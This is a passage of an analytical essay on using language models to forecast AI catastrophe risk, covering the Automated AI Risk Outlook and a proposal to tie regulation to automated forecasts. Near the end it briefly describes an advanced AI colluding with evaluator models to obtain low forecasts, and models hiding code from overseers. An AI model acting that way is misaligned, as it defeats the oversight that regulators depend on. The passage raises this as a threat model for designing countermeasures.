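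The participants were also a different kind of group. Some had nominated themselves through a public form, and each person rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. People who specialise in a danger may know more about it, but they may also have chosen it because it frightened them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and the participants' lack of forecasting records.

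Finally, the 21.5% is conditional on nobody adding new safeguards, whereas LEAP's overall forecast covers whatever governments and companies actually do. When participants assumed practical, affordable safeguards, their average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The researchers described these safeguards only briefly, so participants may have imagined different policies.

The study gives no probability that at least one of the 24 risks becomes catastrophic. By the coherence rule, a person's estimate of that probability would have to be at least as high as their highest estimate for any single risk. Participants gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance and the others at least 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 89%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and many overlap. For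 example, an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two risks.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues argue that many official frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite American dam safety guidelines as support. A dam failure is a single event with a known place and cause, and engineers can estimate how many people live downstream. The Delphi study's catastrophic level, by contrast, could mean a million deaths or several years of expensive fraud, and a government would respond differently to each.

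## The Automated AI Risk Outlook: four language models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of weekly forecasts from four language models on a much longer list of questions than LEAP's. It gives probabilities for global catastrophes, a loss of human control to AI and smaller harms, with deadlines from six months ahead to 2100.

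The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure of ability that Sentinel also used, with at most one model per family. A company can have more than one family, and at launch all four models came from two companies: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

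For harms short of a global catastrophe, AIRO forecasts the cumulative damage from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks, misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) and epidemics caused by people. Deaths, illness and economic losses can all count towards a threshold. The threshold of 100,000 deaths or $220 billion is equivalent to valuing each death at $2.2 million.

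### The launch forecasts

The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the median forecasts of the 30 AI experts in the XPT and of the experts on LEAP.

| Deadline | AIRO, any global catastrophe | AIRO, caused by AI | XPT experts (2022), caused by AI | LEAP experts (2026), caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | – | – |
| 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.35% | 0.3% |
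| 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 12% | 5% |

The models attribute a larger share of the risk to AI than LEAP's experts do. AI accounts for about 70% of AIRO's total risk by 2050, while LEAP's experts put the total risk at 4.2% and the risk from AI at 2%, about half of the total.

If the medians came from a single forecaster, the yearly risk from AI would be 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% between 2031 and 2050, and 0.14% in the second half of the century. Because so little of the risk before 2031 falls in the first year, a year without a catastrophe should lower the 2030 forecast only from 0.47% to 0.46%. Any larger change during that year must come from news, random variation or a change of models.

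### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also asks the models to predict the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and then to forecast the risks assuming higher and lower scores. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded (its 75th percentile), the panel's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

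This factor is much smaller than LEAP's twelvefold difference for 2030, but AIRO compares the model's forecast given a fairly good score in six months with its overall forecast, while LEAP compared forecasts under rapid and slow progress. If a 25th-percentile score lowered AIRO's forecast by as much as a 75th-percentile score raised it, the ratio between the forecasts for fast and slow progress would be 1.42 / 0.58, or about 2.4.

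Some evidence suggests that language models are bad at this kind of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), reports that the institute tested them about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months.

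As with the biosecurity forecasts, the factor of 1.42 is not the causal effect of faster progress. A model might also infer from a high score in March that companies were spending more or that governments had chosen not to intervene. One possible remedy is to ask for forecasts under many combinations of such circumstances and compare those that differ only in AI progress. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but inexpensive to run with language models. To check whether the resulting estimates are accurate, the institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what happens.

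### Two models decide the median

Opus 5 gave the lowest probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The published median of 6% was therefore the average of the middle two forecasts, from Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

Suppose Fable 5.1 gave 5% and GPT-5.5 Pro gave 7%, invented figures that fit the published range and median. The table shows what would happen if a new model replaced one of the four and the other three repeated their forecasts.

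| Model replaced | New model's forecast | Four forecasts, sorted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5%, 5%, 7%, 7.5% | 6% |
| Opus 5 | 7% | 5%, 7%, 7%, 7.5% | 7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2% | 1.5%, 2%, 7%, 7.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | 1%, 1.5%, 5%, 7% | 3.25% |

In the last row, the forecast falls by almost half although nothing has happened in the world. Other ways of combining the forecasts have the same problem. The mean of the original four is 5.25% and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%, and both would change with any of these replacements.

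Models join the panel by scoring well on the capabilities index, so its membership will change most often when AI is progressing fastest. If the forecast rises after an impressive release, the cause could be news of the release or the new model's own forecast. The changing membership also makes the factor of 1.42 hard to check, because some of the models that predicted their own responses may have left the panel by the time the index reaches the higher score.

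LEAP deals with changing membership by comparing the answers of people who responded both times. The institute could do better with language models, because an old model remains available as long as its developer keeps running it. If the old panel gave 6% and the new panel gave 4.5% in the week of a change, readers would know that the new member accounted for the 1.5-point drop. A rise from 4.5% to 5% the next week would then have some other cause. An old model can't serve as the reference forever, though. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, forecasts become less accurate as a model's training data ages, even when the model can look up recent news.

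### The same model on another day

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can run different searches and give a different probability when someone repeats the question. Suppose each of the four forecasts in the example varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between two weekly medians would then have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the line could easily go from 6% to 7% in a week without any news. Averaging five runs of each model would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.4 points. Metaculus combines five forecasts to produce each answer from its own baseline bots.

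Researchers could easily run AIRO several times on the same day to measure the random variation in its forecasts directly, because a language model doesn't remember its last answer or get bored as a person would. They could also try different wordings and the "1 in X" format, which greatly changed people's estimates of tiny risks. The test for excessive movement in a series of forecasts would also work for AIRO if the models stayed the same.

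### Four models are not four opinions

Even a perfectly stable panel could be consistently wrong. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the four models search the same web, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, the four models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for correlated forecasters.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question, which gives an idea of how similar language models are.

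| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The models also agreed about the cause, naming a loss of control over AI as the main danger in 88% of answers and malicious use in almost none. If all four of AIRO's models overlooked terrorists and hostile governments in the same way, taking the median of their forecasts would not correct the omission.

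Newer models gave more similar answers than older ones, but not higher estimates. The standard deviation of the answers was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. Better models might be converging on the right answer, or they might have learned the same conventional one. Because AIRO always uses recent models, its range could narrow over the years only because the models have learned the same conventional answer, and readers could easily mistake this for growing certainty.

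A larger panel would help only if the additional models were both good and different. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of forecasting bots with ten of Metaculus' best human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below. Separate bots can also be built on the same model. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, each of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey had used a recent version of GPT-5.

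Some developers look for models that make different mistakes. The forecasting company Mantic tested combinations and chose Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and an open OpenAI model that Mantic had trained further. AIRO instead selects for general ability, so it has two models from each of two companies. Limiting AIRO to one model per company would be a simple improvement, but it would have to accept some models with lower scores.

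### How good are language models at forecasting?

The case for trusting AIRO rests mainly on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

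The finding that Cassi's system was "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is weak. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show a difference but don't rule one out. The superforecasters also last took part in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the latest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

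Metaculus has more direct evidence, because its people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The human team's lead over the best bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now very close to the best people. Most of these systems are specialised programs built around one or more general models. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised programs. AIRO's four forecasters are general models with a research tool.

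Short-term accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on AIRO's main questions. A system can appear on the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, while AIRO's deadlines run to 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems put the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could have reasoned from the same evidence and missed the same thing. The two systems also put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, then decided that the question was outside their competence.

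Matching superforecasters isn't very reassuring when the subject is AI itself. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, and according to Alexander, AI forecasters have the same weakness. In summer 2026, shortly before OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models did worse on questions involving accelerating growth or a sudden change in conditions, the kinds of change a forecaster would need to anticipate in a rapid AI takeoff.

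These errors would tend to make AIRO's forecasts too low. In the experiment with simulated cities, models' forecasts for rare events were too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger on questions about AI catastrophes.

### Do the models repeat human estimates?

ForecastBench usually shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a model can do well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate.

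Dominus also used an experiment in which the institute gave its baseline models the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. These models couldn't search for news, so AIRO's models should do better without a price, but the experiment shows how much of a good score can come from other people's judgement.

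For AI catastrophes, the closest thing to a market price is the estimates that experts have already published. AIRO's forecasts are very close to the XPT experts' medians, which have been public for years. The 241 models typically answered 10%, a figure that prominent people such as Hinton and Amodei have also mentioned. The models may have weighed the evidence and reached similar conclusions, or they may have started from the published numbers and adjusted them slightly, in which case AIRO adds little to the XPT.

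The institute could test this by running each model twice, once with published forecasts of AI risk blocked from its searches. That wouldn't remove the numbers a model learned in training, but it would show how much the search results affect its forecasts. The sources each model lists would also help. AIRO's own forecasts are now on the web, and if the models find them, last week's forecasts could influence this week's.

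The companies that train the models also have an interest in how dangerous AI seems. They could make a model play down the risk to discourage regulation, or emphasise it to appear responsible. AIRO's launch forecasts show no simple pattern by company. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% for 2050, while its Fable 5.1 must have given at least 4.5%, because it and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6% and neither gave more than 7.5%. But nobody could detect a bias shared by both companies from these numbers. The incentive to influence the models would be much stronger if their forecasts had legal consequences.

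### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

The economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) proposed tying regulation to automated forecasts in June, three months before AIRO's launch. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on leading language models. These "evaluators" could read, but not change, the code, training records and research notes of every leading AI company. They would forecast dangerous events 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

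The aim is to act before a dangerous ability appears. Many proposals require safeguards only once a model passes a test, when it may already be dangerous. Outside forecasters see mainly what companies choose to publish, while an evaluator could notice that an unfinished model was improving unusually fast.

Abaluck's example question is how likely an AI-assisted biological incident is to kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI gives the public general access to a future model, GPT-7, through its API a year earlier without stronger biosecurity safeguards. Access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary or substantial cause of the incident. The forecast must be conditional on this release, because an evaluator that expected regulators to step in would otherwise give a low probability, which would stop them from doing so.

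But the condition also makes the most important forecasts impossible to check. If a high forecast leads to a pause, OpenAI doesn't release the model, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Abaluck wants to validate the evaluators first on more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. He would also use superforecasters alongside the evaluators until the evaluators had demonstrably caught up. Success on those questions would show that inside information helps, but applying that result to forecasts of a million deaths would require as much extrapolation as applying ForecastBench results to AIRO.

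He considers several ways that companies or models could defeat the system. An advanced model might collude with the evaluators, for example by offering them something for a low forecast, so he would use evaluators of different origins and keep their identities secret from the companies. That may be difficult when two companies make all four of the highest-scoring eligible models, as they did at AIRO's launch. Companies might also hide information, and he proposes penalties for this up to criminal liability. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent the models from hiding code.

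To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities. Only regulators would see the explanations, so the public would have to accept a pause without seeing the reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing restrictions on unexplained probabilities would then be even stronger.

Abaluck does not set a threshold, but he considers immediate action necessary if the risk of extinction within a year exceeds 10%. AIRO's 12-month forecast for the death of a tenth of humanity from AI is a thousandth of that, so a useful threshold would probably have to be far below 10%, where forecasts are least reliable. Random variation would also cause false alarms. If it had a 1% chance of pushing the forecast over the threshold each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of at least one unnecessary pause in a year would be 41%. Requiring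 several high readings in a row would reduce that chance but would slow the response.

The rule for combining risks also matters. Abaluck suggests the headline number might be the highest of the individual risks. Two independent risks of 4% would then fall below a 5% threshold for action, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be 7.8%.

He also accepts that regulators would ideally know how much each policy would reduce the risk. His conditional forecasts could show that continuing as planned was dangerous, but not whether a pause, better safeguards or tighter security would help most.
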